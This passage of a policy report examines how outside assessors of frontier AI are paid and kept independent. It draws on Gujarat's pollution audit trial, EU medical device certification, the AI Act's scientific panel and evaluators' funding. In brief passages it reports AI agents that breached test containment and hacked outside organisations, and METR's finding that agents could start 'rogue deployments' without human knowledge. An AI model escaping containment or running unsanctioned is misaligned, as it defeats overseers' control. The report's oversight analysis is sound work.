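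Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. The estimate of benefits relies on strong assumptions about the harm from pollution.

### Which change made the difference

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together because they had too few plants to test each one separately. The trial therefore cannot show how much each contributed to the improvement.

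Two findings suggest that checking matters. When bonuses began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one. Audit firms whose work the colleges had recently checked also became more accurate at plants under the old system, perhaps because they realised that checks could happen there too. Both findings are weaker evidence than the main results because the researchers did not randomise the timing of the bonuses or design the trial to isolate the checks.

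The higher fee made honest work affordable, but it probably would not have been enough without the other changes, which gave auditors a reason to do that work. The new fee paid about 21,000 rupees more per audit than the old system, but an auditor who had been inventing readings had to spend about 26,000 more to take them properly. Such an auditor would have earned more by accepting the new fee and continuing to cheat.

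### Why the result may not carry over to AI

The blogger gulzar05 (2015) argues that the trial proved the obvious, and that the old system was so bad that any comparison with it was misleading. The criticism is fair about the size of the effect. Evaluators such as METR have a reputation to protect and do not sell reports for less than the cost of testing, so AI assessment probably has less false reporting to remove. Duflo and colleagues agree that reputation can matter more in a market with few auditors, but point out that it did not keep reporting reliable in concentrated markets in the United States.

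Pollution is also much easier to check than an AI assessment. Two competent teams that measure the same chimney should get similar results. A second team could re-run an AI coding test in much the same way, but no comparable measurement shows whether a developer's safety argument is convincing. Paying assessors a bonus for agreeing with the second team on that question would encourage them to guess what the team would think.

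Above all, Gujarat had plenty of auditors. More volunteered in both years than the trial needed, so the researchers had to ration the work. Random assignment works when any certified auditor can do the job, but it could give a difficult biosecurity case to someone who knows little biology. EMA's committee instead appoints rapporteurs mainly for their competence. The repeat measurements in Gujarat also required a second group of experts, from colleges that normally audited the most polluting plants. An AI authority would struggle to find enough experts for the first assessments, and would need still more to check them.

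Reassigning auditors frequently would waste some of their time. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where it takes effort to get to know a client, as in financial auditing. Frontier AI is probably similar, since an assessor has to learn how a developer trains and safeguards its models. Longer assignments save that effort but give assessors and developers more time to grow close. The trial lasted two years, which may have been too short to reveal some problems, such as collusion between auditors and the people checking them.

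### What Gujarat kept

The pollution board approved the reform in 2012 but needed the High Court's consent, so the reform did not start until January 2015, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a report by 3ie, which helped fund the trial. Software now assigns auditors at random across the state, and plants pay a set fee. This is closer to the rapporteur proposal for AI than the trial was, because the companies pay but cannot choose the assessor or negotiate the price.

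J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, which announced the reform, promised that someone would double-check the auditors' work. But by 2019 the board's officials were still only reading the reports, and nobody was repeating measurements at the plants. Officials gave no reason, but 3ie suggests that a lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, may have prevented the checks. The trial never tested random assignment and fixed fees without repeat measurements, so the statewide scheme may work less well than the trial did.

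Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, consulted widely on similar schemes but had not changed their rules by 2019. Neither had a system of independent auditors to build on.

India adopted random assignment nationally in August 2025, in the Environment Audit Rules issued by the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025). The rules leave audit fees to later guidelines. They bar auditors from having other financial ties to a plant, but Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) notes that they do not mention conflicts of interest from how auditors are paid. The rules also list audits assigned by the plant among an auditor's tasks, which seems to conflict with random assignment.

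If an auditor and a government official disagree, the official's report prevails. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that this rule makes private audits purely advisory. But the rule also lets the regulator overrule a bad audit.

### European device makers and the PIP scandal

In the European Union, many medical devices need a certificate from a private certifier, known as a notified body. The manufacturer chooses the certifier, signs a contract with it and pays it, much as plants did with their auditors under Gujarat's old system.

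The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants with a certificate from the German firm TÜV Rheinland, but filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries had received PIP implants by the time the fraud came to light in 2010, according to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit* (2015). PIP's founder later received a four-year prison sentence.

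TÜV Rheinland said its job was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants, as Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015) reports. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or check manufacturers' business records, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case*.

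French courts reached conflicting decisions about the firm's liability. In 2021 an appeals court found that the firm should have noticed that PIP was buying far too little approved gel for the number of implants it made, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). Three months later another appeals court dismissed many of the claims against the firm. A more recent ruling ordered it to pay more than €10 million to 605 of 1,319 plaintiffs, Implant Register's *Testing company to pay more than ten million euros* (2024) reports.

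None of this proves that TÜV Rheinland overlooked the fraud to keep a client, and French criminal courts treated the firm as one of PIP's victims. But a certifier that competes for contracts has little commercial reason to check more than the rules require. Repeat measurements like those in Gujarat, on implants taken from shops or hospitals, might have exposed the fraud no matter who was paying.

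### From too few certifiers to layoffs

Mezher (2017), in *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies*, reports that the PIP case heavily influenced the EU's revision of its device rules. Certifiers had to qualify again under the stricter rules, and by 2020 only 18 had done so for general medical devices. RAPS reports that the number had risen to 42 by 2023, but applications still exceeded certificates by nearly 10,000.

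There were 52 by February 2026. The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026) gives the running totals under the new rules.

| Date | Applications so far | Certificates so far |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | 1,840 | 224 |
| October 2022 | 8,120 | 1,990 |
| October 2023 | 17,846 | 5,599 |
| October 2024 | 28,037 | 10,497 |
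| October 2025 | 33,107 | 17,507 |
| February 2026 | 32,898 | 18,010 |

The gap between the columns is larger than the real backlog because the applications include some that certifiers refused or manufacturers withdrew. Applications fall slightly at the end because some certifiers changed how they count them.

Manufacturers caused part of the delay by submitting incomplete files, which hiring more certifiers would not fix. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Team NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* that 65% of files for general medical devices lacked at least half the required information. Reviews typically take 13 to 18 months.

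Certifiers had paid for an expansion with fees for individual cases, but those fees did not sustain it when applications slowed. By 2025 certifiers had too little work, and they cut their own assessment staff by 8% and their subcontractors by 21%. Their trade association warned that some might close. Training a replacement takes 12 to 18 months, so certifiers cannot quickly rebuild their teams if demand returns.

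## The EU's scientific panel for AI and its paid rapporteurs

The European Union already has a shared pool of AI experts whom it can appoint as rapporteurs and pay by the task. Article 68 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, provides for this scientific panel. The panel advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, and national authorities can also call on its members. It is the closest existing counterpart to the European Medicines Agency (EMA) system for medicines, but the payments go to individuals and are not funded by developers.

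### Sixty experts and their nationalities

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) limits the panel to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. Each EU country, along with Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, should have one to three nationals on the panel, provided that enough qualified people apply and the panel still covers the subjects it needs. At least four-fifths of the members must be nationals of these 30 countries, which leaves up to 12 places for people from elsewhere.

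The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) required applicants to have a PhD or equivalent experience and proven expertise in at least one of eight areas, such as model evaluation, cyberattacks or measuring the computing power used in training. Applications closed on 14 September 2025. The Commission announced the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). At the pace METR has measured, the length of tasks that frontier models can complete would have doubled twice between those dates.

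The European Commission's list of members includes 49 people from 29 of the 30 countries (all but Liechtenstein) and 11 from elsewhere, including the United States, Britain, Canada and China. Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden each have three members, the maximum. The places are spread more evenly than EMA's payments, nearly half of which go to five countries. But the Commission chooses rapporteurs mainly for their expertise and availability, so a few members could still do most of the work.

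The quotas can exclude good candidates. Many of the best frontier AI assessors work in the United States and Britain, and the panel has only one place left for anyone from outside the 30 countries. But the limit applies to nationality rather than residence, so a Swede working for an evaluator in California takes a Swedish place.

Most members work at universities. Others come from the small group of organisations that already test frontier models. They include Marius Hobbhahn, co-founder of Apollo Research, and Adam Gleave, co-founder of the research nonprofit FAR.AI. Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, is also a member.

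The panel adds assessment capacity when it uses a professor who would otherwise not have examined frontier models, but the time Hobbhahn spends on it may reduce the time he spends on Apollo's work. The total capacity is small because members keep their other jobs. If each gave the panel 20 working days a year, it would have 1,200 days, equivalent to about five or six full-time staff.

### Independence from developers

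Members cannot work for a provider of AI systems or general-purpose AI models during their term, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. This rule covers far more companies than the frontier developers, so a consultant to a small company that sells medical AI could break it, even though the company has nothing to do with the models the panel examines.

The rules set no cooling-off period, so former employees of developers can join the panel as soon as they leave, though they have to declare their jobs, consultancy and research funding from the past five years. Brundage, for example, worked at OpenAI until 2024. Admitting former employees gives the panel people who know how developers work, but some may remain loyal to a former employer or hope to return.

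The rule is less clear about members whose employers do business with a developer, because it refers to the expert's own contracts. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires a broader test when the Commission appoints an expert to evaluate a model on its behalf. The Commission must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources the expert shares with a developer, and any contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months.

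The Commission also has to consider whether the expert has already carried out evaluations for it. Such work can count against an expert, whereas EMA counts experience in a rapporteur's favour. This helps prevent evaluators from becoming dependent on the Commission, but makes it harder to build an experienced team. None of these ties automatically disqualifies anyone. But if the Commission applied the test strictly, it could rule out many of the most experienced people, because they gained their experience by testing models for developers.

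### Advice, alerts and evaluations

The panel mostly advises the AI Office on how to test models and which models pose "systemic risks", meaning risks from the most capable models that could affect the EU as a whole. The law presumes that a model poses such risks if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations.

The panel can also send the AI Office a formal warning, known as a qualified alert, if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the criteria for systemic risk. A majority of members must approve the alert, which means 31 votes on a full panel. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving the complete alert to decide whether to act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the office can demand information from the developer, evaluate the model or ask the developer to take measures. It can also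 close the alert without taking action.

If a third of the panel approves, a rapporteur can ask the AI Office to obtain documents from a developer. The AI Office can refuse if it considers the request unnecessary or disproportionate. If it agrees, only the rapporteur and the other members appointed to the task, called contributors, may read the documents. There are normally two contributors, so up to 57 members might have to vote on an alert without seeing the evidence behind it. Unlike EMA committee members, who may defer to rapporteurs for lack of time, these members may have to defer because they are not allowed to read the file.

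For a full evaluation, the Commission can appoint panel members directly, choose experts from a separate standing list or hire an organisation through public procurement. It can demand whatever access the evaluation requires, including the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), its source code and everything the developer's employees can use. It can also make the developer turn off logging that would reveal what the testers did.

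These powers have been in force since August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Fees cannot make a developer grant access, but these powers put pressure on it to do so. METR's access to Anthropic depends on the company's consent, while a developer that refuses the Commission access risks a fine. The developer can object that an expert lacks the required independence or expertise, but the Commission decides whether the objection is justified.

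### The panel's first six months

On 9 October 2026, the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which developers had lost control of AI models. Euronews reported the following week that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. It was unclear whether the AI Act covered models that escape from a test environment (Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026)).

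Panel members contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from the two companies. The AI Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, including whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed as a result. This is an efficient use of scarce experts, because a few hours of their time can help officials ask for evidence they might not have known existed, but assessing a model takes much more work.

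The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, members discussed what their initial work should cover in five areas:

- evaluation methods;
- cyber risks;
- harmful manipulation and risks to society;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks;
- loss of control.

The Commission's account mentions no qualified alert or completed assessment. Nearly six months after its appointment, the panel was still planning much of its work, so there is no evidence yet of how well its rapporteurs assess models or whether the pay is enough to attract them.

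### Paid requests and unpaid alerts

The Commission pays panel members only when it has appointed them as rapporteur or contributor for a task the AI Office requested. It also reimburses travel and, in some cases, living expenses, as far as its budget allows.

Neither the European Commission's regulation nor the call for applications gives a rate; both refer to general provisions on paying experts. An older Commission scale for its scientific committees in other fields set €385 for each day of meetings and varied the rapporteur's payment with the complexity and length of the work.

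If the AI panel paid €385 for every working day, a task that took the rapporteur 20 days and two contributors ten days each would cost €15,400. National agencies appear to earn €207 an hour from EMA for assessing new uses of medicines, or €1,656 for an eight-hour day. That is more than four times the €385, though it includes the agencies' overheads.

A low rate may not deter a professor who already has a salary and wants to influence AI policy. It would be a bigger problem for a freelance expert, or for an evaluator that has to replace a senior employee for a month. The panel therefore relies on a hidden subsidy from universities and other employers, which let their staff do this work. An employer could withdraw that subsidy by asking the member to spend more time on their regular job.

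Members can also start work on an alert or another task on their own initiative. As the payment rule is worded, this work is unpaid because the AI Office has not requested it. If the AI Office later acts on an alert, a rapporteur and two contributors advise the Commission on what measures to take, and they could be paid for that advice even if the members who raised the alert were not.

The AI Office could avoid this by asking the panel to investigate a model, since alerts are among the panel's official tasks. But the AI Office would already have to be concerned about the model to ask, and an independent alert is most useful when the office has overlooked a problem or is reluctant to act. Members working on their own initiative may also struggle to get evidence, because only an appointed rapporteur can ask the AI Office for a developer's documents.

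Paying experts for each alert would reward them for raising weak ones. A small fixed payment for each preliminary investigation, whether or not it led to an alert, would avoid that problem. The number of investigations would need a limit, or experts could start them for the money.

### What national authorities pay

Article 69 of the AI Act lets EU countries call on panel members for help with enforcement. Under the original text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 69 Access to the Pool of Experts by the Member States*, countries might have to pay fees, and the Commission would set their structure and level in the panel's implementing regulation. The Commission had to consider cost-effectiveness and the need to give every country effective access to the experts, which could have justified lower fees for small countries. But the regulation it adopted in 2025 contained no fee schedule.

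In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced this part of Article 69. Countries may still have to pay, but at a rate equivalent to what the Commission pays panel members. The new wording no longer mentions recoverable costs, and its rule on fees no longer mentions access for all countries.

| | 2024 wording | 2026 wording |
|---|---|---|
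| Do countries have to pay? | They may have to | They may have to |
| Level of the fee | For the Commission to set in the panel's regulation | Equivalent to the Commission's own rate |
| Other costs | The Commission could make some recoverable | Not mentioned |
| Access for all countries | A factor in setting the fee | Not a factor in setting the fee |

Under the change, a small country such as Malta would pay the same rate as Germany, and a richer country could not offer more to get an expert first. But the change also removes an explicit reason for the Commission to give Malta a discount.

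The fee is unlikely to be the main obstacle, though. At €385 a day, 30 days of work would cost €11,550. Even at four times that rate, it would cost about €46,000, less than half the cost of employing one specialist at €100,000 a year. A country that only occasionally needs this expertise would save a lot by using the panel.

Getting an expert's time could be harder. If each of the 27 EU countries requested one task a year, and each task required a rapporteur and two contributors, the panel's 60 part-time members would have to fill 81 positions on top of any work for the AI Office. The fee is low and uniform, and it cannot rise to attract more experts when demand is high, so someone has to ration their time.

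The AI Office decides within two weeks of a complete request whether the panel's help is necessary and proportionate, taking into account the panel's capacity and the need to give every country effective access. Small countries therefore keep some protection in how experts are allocated, although they have lost it in how fees are set. But the AI Office is likely to be the panel's biggest user, so it has an interest in keeping the best experts for its own work.

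The payment rules also do not clearly guarantee experts a fee for helping a national authority when its country does not have to pay. The Commission must pay for tasks that the AI Office requests, but national authorities request this help themselves.

National authorities will probably use the panel mostly for AI products, because the Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models. The 2026 amendments also give the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for many AI systems built on a model from the same developer or another company in its group. The Commission is therefore essentially the only user of the shared pool for frontier models.

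### The AI Office's staff and contractors

The panel supplements the AI Office's staff. The 2026 amendments require the EU to give the AI Office adequate resources for enforcement, and their preamble calls for enough permanent employees with deep technical expertise. But the requirement is subject to the EU's normal budget process and doesn't specify an amount of funding or a number of posts. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

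The AI Office also buys expertise from outside organisations. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for technical help worth €9 million, split into six contracts (MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025)). Five of the six deal with specific systemic risks, according to the tender notice (the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*).

A consortium led by FAR.AI won the contract on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It will describe how someone could misuse AI, provide tests for those scenarios and assess frontier models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. This involves much more hands-on testing than the panel has done so far.

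If an assessor costs €350,000 a year, €9 million would pay for about 26 years of one person's work. An even split would fund roughly four people for a year on each of the six contracts, with nothing left for computing power. The spending would add capacity only if the contractors hired new people rather than moved staff from other projects.

The AI Office's sources of expertise overlap. Gleave sits on the panel that advises on evaluation methods, and the organisation he co-founded designs tests for the AI Office. The panel's secretariat, which the AI Office runs with the Commission's research centre, is responsible for managing such conflicts of interest. Because of the overlap, counting panel members and contractors separately would exaggerate how many experts the AI Office can use.

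Article 84 of the AI Act also provides for Union AI testing support. The Commission designates organisations to test AI for the authorities and give them independent technical advice. Unlike an individual expert, such an organisation can maintain equipment and a team of engineers. The current text of Article 69, published by ai-act-law.eu, requires the Commission to coordinate this support efficiently with the panel's work. A national authority could, for example, have a testing organisation run an experiment and ask a panel member to interpret the results.

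The AI Office has also been working on qualification and independence requirements for the external evaluators that assess models under the EU's code of practice. The European Commission keeps this work separate from the rules for its own experts, so an evaluator could be independent enough for a developer's assessment but not for an official one.

### Charges on developers

The Commission's 2026 regulation on evaluations does not make frontier developers pay for the official assessment of their models. A developer has to provide access, which takes some staff time and computing power, but the public pays the experts. The 2026 amendments introduce two charges, but both apply to AI systems, meaning products built on models, and not to the models themselves.

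The first applies to certain high-risk systems that need an outside assessment before they can go on sale. If the AI Office oversees such a system, the company applies to the Commission, which assigns the assessment to a private certifier. The company pays the certifier directly, but the certifier acts on the Commission's behalf, and the Commission can take the work away if the certifier does it badly.

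This is much closer to the rapporteur model than medical device certification is, where the manufacturer chooses its certifier. But it will cover few products, because most high-risk uses of AI do not require an outside assessment. Among the systems the AI Office supervises, the main exception is biometric identification and similar technology, and the requirements for those systems do not apply until December 2027.

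The other charge lets the AI Office recover the full cost of supervision and enforcement, including staff and technical resources, in cases of non-compliance. For example, it applies if a frontier developer builds a chatbot on its own model and the chatbot breaks the rules. But the charge cannot provide a steady budget, because the AI Office recovers nothing for an investigation that finds no violation.

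Recovering costs only when it finds a violation could give the AI Office a small financial reason to find one. The European Medicines Agency avoids this problem by charging the same fee whatever the outcome. Companies can challenge the AI Office's decisions in court, which should discourage it from inventing violations to recover its costs. Any fines go to the EU's general budget rather than to the AI Office.

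### How the panel differs from EMA's system

The two systems use the word "rapporteur" for rather different jobs.

| | EMA | AI scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the payment | Normally the national agency | The individual expert |
| Who funds it | Mainly the companies EMA regulates | The EU, or possibly a national authority that asks for help |
| Amount | Set in law for each procedure | The Commission's general rates, with no sum in the panel's rules |
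| Who picks the rapporteur | The committee's chair | The Commission, after consulting the panel's chair |
| Other assessors | Usually a separate team led by a co-rapporteur | Normally two contributors to the same task |
| Income between assessments | Annual payments for authorised medicines | None |

The most important difference is that a national medicines agency can use its rapporteur fee to pay a team of doctors, chemists and statisticians, and train a junior assessor alongside them. Members of the AI panel serve in a personal capacity and cannot delegate their responsibilities, so their fee pays for their own time but does not create a team that could take on the next case.

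The panel also has no equivalent of the annual payments that help medicines agencies keep permanent staff. A panel member may receive one task this year and none the next. This income is too irregular for anyone to sensibly leave a permanent job for it, or for a university to justify a new post.

Paying institutions instead of individual experts would make the panel work more like EMA. A university or public institute could hold the appointment, receive the fee and assign several people to the work, perhaps with partners in other countries, as in EMA's multinational teams. But the Commission would then have to check the institution's financial ties as well as the expert's, and the largest institutions might win most of the work. The AI Office's contracts already allow something similar, although a contractor has no guarantee of further work when its contract ends.

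Public funding protects the panel from the pressure developers could put on a body that depended on their fees. But when developers release more models, the AI Office needs politicians to approve more money, whereas EMA's income rises with the number of applications companies submit.

Public funding still leaves some pressure on the experts. The Commission chooses who gets paid tasks and whose term to renew, so a member who wants more work has a reason not to embarrass it. This incentive is probably weak for a professor with a secure job and a small fee. The Commission must also publish the panel's opinions, except where that would reveal confidential information or harm the EU's strategic interests, so outsiders can see some of the advice it chose to ignore.

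## Who funds the outside evaluators of frontier models

The EU's scientific panel has barely begun its work, and most outside testing of frontier models still happens under private contracts. Brundage and colleagues report that developers and evaluators almost always negotiate these contracts one at a time and keep the terms confidential. Some developers do not name the evaluators they use. Outsiders therefore know little about who pays beyond what the two sides choose to publish.

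### What 75 system cards reveal

Developers often release a new model with a system card, a document describing the model's capabilities, risks and test results. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, traced every evaluation in 75 public system cards to the organisation behind it and that organisation's funders.

Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal. That leaves about 166 outside evaluations, or roughly two per card. The same outside evaluators appear in different developers' cards, and some receive money from developers whose models they help evaluate.

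The funding came largely from a small set of foundations, companies and governments, and it was significantly more concentrated than chance would produce. The comparison with chance is needed because a small number of grants can look concentrated even when nobody intends it. Suppose ten funders are equally likely to make each of 20 grants. If each made exactly two, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index of concentration would be 1,000. Random allocation gives an average of 1,450, because some funders happen to make four or five grants and others none. An index of 1,500 would therefore not be evidence of unusual concentration, but chance would almost never produce an index of 3,000.

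A departure from chance is unsurprising, though, because foundations differ in wealth and in how much they care about AI. A significant result also doesn't measure how much power the largest funders have, which depends on whether an evaluator could replace one that withdrew.

The study could only map what evaluators and funders disclose. Google DeepMind, for example, often mentions outside assessments without naming the assessors, according to Brundage and colleagues. The true concentration could be higher or lower because some funders are undisclosed. Counting evaluations also gives a quick benchmark the same weight as weeks of investigation. Developers also decide what goes into their cards.

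The balance between inside and outside testing may differ for other risks. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* covers 186 release reports from developers and 248 outside sources on subjects such as bias, privacy and environmental costs. It describes the developers' reporting on these subjects as sparse and often superficial.

### METR: donations and free computing

METR takes no money from AI companies. Its donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, the UK government's AI Security Institute and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the EU's AI Office on assessing the risk that people lose control of AI systems.

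METR has become stricter about donations. Barnes wrote in an older post, *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, that METR was open to gifts from developers' employees, as long as the donors were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR now refuses any donation that an employee of a frontier company makes or directs. This probably costs it some money, because many of those employees are well paid and some worry about AI risk.

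Developers give METR free tokens, the units of text by which they charge for using a model. METR uses these tokens for general research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Barnes listed free access among the sources of METR's conflicting incentives. If a developer stopped providing it, METR would have to spend donations on computing or run fewer experiments.

METR does not accept compensation for its assessments, but it usually needs the developer's cooperation. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models from March 2023 to September 2026. Twelve were produced in partnership with the developer, and the other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models whose weights anyone can download.

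METR's freedom to publish varies between projects. Some earlier agreements required it to submit evaluation reports to the company for approval. METR negotiated better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Each company shared its most capable internal models and non-public information about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote each company a private report, and the company then decided which non-public information METR could disclose.

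The public report did not need the companies' approval. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust.

Any company that had not yet approved the release of its information could withdraw from the pilot without METR disclosing it. Readers therefore cannot know whether a fifth company took part and left.

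### Apollo Research and Epoch AI: paid work

Apollo Research generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market rate. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it wants evaluation to develop like larger, established industries, in which evaluators charge for their work. It does not accept payment that depends on the result, and it refuses other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate.

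Unlike METR, an evaluator that earns enough from each assessment can expand when demand rises without waiting for a donor, but it also has to keep its customers.

Apollo gives each new project its highest level of confidentiality by default, and anyone who wants to share more has to justify it. One reason is that some research could help people do harm. But outsiders may be unable to tell whether Apollo withheld something for safety or because a client wanted it kept private.

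Epoch AI studies trends in AI and runs FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that people use to compare models. It also sells services to OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose models are among those compared. Its *Support us* page lists three projects for OpenAI: developing FrontierMath, auditing the benchmark's data, and building a verifier for a set of open problems. Its projects for Google DeepMind include model evaluations and testing an AI mathematician on FrontierMath.

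This does not mean that Epoch favours either company. A hard benchmark is expensive to write, and a developer that wants one has good reason to pay. But the buyer might learn more about the test than its rivals do, so the contract's terms on access to the questions matter as much as the price.

Epoch discloses these projects, although it may leave out those worth less than $30,000. One of them is a software engineering benchmark that METR hired Epoch to build, and both organisations advise the AI Office. If an authority asked both for a second opinion, the two teams might rely on some of the same tests.

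### Dependence on access

An evaluator that charges nothing may still fear losing a developer's cooperation. Brundage and colleagues warn that, because developers grant access voluntarily, evaluators may feel pressure to avoid findings that could put future access at risk.

A developer can also make an evaluation difficult without refusing access. Some providers have updated a model during testing or substituted a weaker version when their servers were overloaded. Most of these changes are probably accidental, but an outside team often cannot detect them. Developers also often decline to rule out training on an evaluator's questions. If they do, the evaluator may lose a test that took months to write.

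*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that most outside evaluations have not included access to the live systems that developers use internally, which makes it hard to judge whether a company's safeguards work in practice.

METR has been unusually open about how this dependence affects its work. In the Frontier Risk Report, it says that it offered the silent exit and challenged relatively few redactions because it needed good relationships with companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

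METR says that its relationships with the companies affected its decisions about whether to leave out weak claims. Leaving them out is often good practice, but METR might have treated the same evidence differently if the companies had been legally required to cooperate. It had no obvious reason to admit this influence unless it was real, so its admission is better evidence of the problem than a critic's suspicion.

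Dependence has not prevented METR from publishing criticism. METR wrote in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic still worked with METR on an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 that September. But this example involves only one company and one well-known evaluator. Dropping METR after a bad review would have attracted attention, while a developer could drop an obscure evaluator unnoticed.

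### Hopes of repeat work

A rule against paying for favourable results does little to keep an evaluator impartial if it hopes the developer will hire it again. The developer can also decide not to hire anyone. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores OpenAI's framework 25% on its commitment to have third parties replicate evaluations. OpenAI promises to work with third parties only if it decides that a model needs deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible". An Illinois law will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, but developers will still choose whom to hire.

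Other professions limit how much an auditor can earn from one client. Brundage and colleagues cite thresholds of 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, but doubt that these would work for frontier AI, where there are few potential clients. The table below shows how much income an evaluator would need from other sources to stay within each limit if all its frontier clients paid the same amount.

| Frontier developers as clients | Other income needed under a 15% limit | Other income needed under a 10% limit |
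|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70% | 80% |
| 4 | 40% | 60% |
| 6 | 10% | 40% |
| 8 | None | 20% |
| 10 | None | None |

An evaluator with four frontier clients could meet the 15% limit by doing 40% of its work for governments, smaller AI companies or other customers. That would make it more independent, but its experts would spend less time on frontier models. Donations would help without taking up staff time, though not every donor wants to subsidise an organisation that also charges rich companies.

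### Jobs and shares

Assessors may also hope to work for a developer, where the pay is higher. Barnes described what AI companies offer as "skyrocketing". An assessor who plans to apply to a company next year has a reason not to annoy it now. This incentive affects individuals, so it remains even if their employer takes no money from developers.

Shares create a more direct conflict. An assessor who holds $2 million of a developer's shares would lose $100,000 if a critical report reduced their value by 5%. Many people best qualified to assess frontier models own such shares because they used to work for a developer. Some cannot sell them quickly because many frontier developers are not publicly traded.

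Apollo excludes staff from an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the organisation concerned. The rule is sensible but could be hard on a small evaluator. In a team of 18, excluding three people would remove a sixth of the staff, and perhaps the only ones who understand how that developer trains its models.

Brundage and colleagues propose a compromise in which the lead auditor would own no shares directly in the company and would disclose indirect interests. Other members of the team could own shares if they disclosed them. The lead auditor may still own shares indirectly, through a pension or index fund that invests in big technology companies, and the rules for such cases are not yet settled.

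Brundage and colleagues suggest that cooling-off periods should normally apply to former employees, but if a long one would exclude too many experts, a recent employee could join the audit as a subcontractor with a narrow technical task. The subcontractor could then end up doing all the important work while the lead auditor only provides a name. To reduce this risk, they suggest requiring lead auditors to sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing.

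These exceptions would keep more experts available, but they also weaken the protections against bias where expertise is scarcest. If the only expert on the team who understands a developer's safeguards owns shares in that developer, the lead auditor may be unable to tell whether that expert's judgement is biased.

### The AEF-1 standard

Evaluators have started to set common terms for their work. In December 2025, eight organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum. The founders include METR; the research institute RAND; SecureBio, which assesses biological risks; and AVERI, where Brundage works. The forum's first standard, AEF-1, sets baseline conditions for evaluators to use when drafting agreements with developers.

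AEF-1 emphasises independence and requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. Brundage and colleagues also cite it to support the principles that payment should not depend on the results and that evaluators should be free to choose their own methods instead of just checking the developer's.

SecureBio says its principles go further than AEF-1 and that it follows them in every assessment. It has tested several models before release, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's federal innovation department (ISED), also proposes disclosure of potential conflicts of interest as a minimum requirement.

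The standard is voluntary, so a developer that dislikes its terms can look for an evaluator that doesn't follow it. The shortage of evaluators makes this harder. If the few teams that can test a model for biological risks all insist on the same terms, a developer has little choice but to accept them or go without an outside assessment. As more evaluators enter the market, finding one with lower standards will become easier.

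Disclosing a conflict of interest lets readers treat a report with caution, but they still can't tell how much the conflict changed the conclusions. METR's account of its own compromises is more informative than a list of funders, but readers don't know which claims METR left out.

Brundage and colleagues therefore want other safeguards as well:

- standard contracts, which would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor;
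- strict separation between auditing and consulting;
- a public register of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes;
- a body that inspects audits and can revoke an auditor's accreditation.

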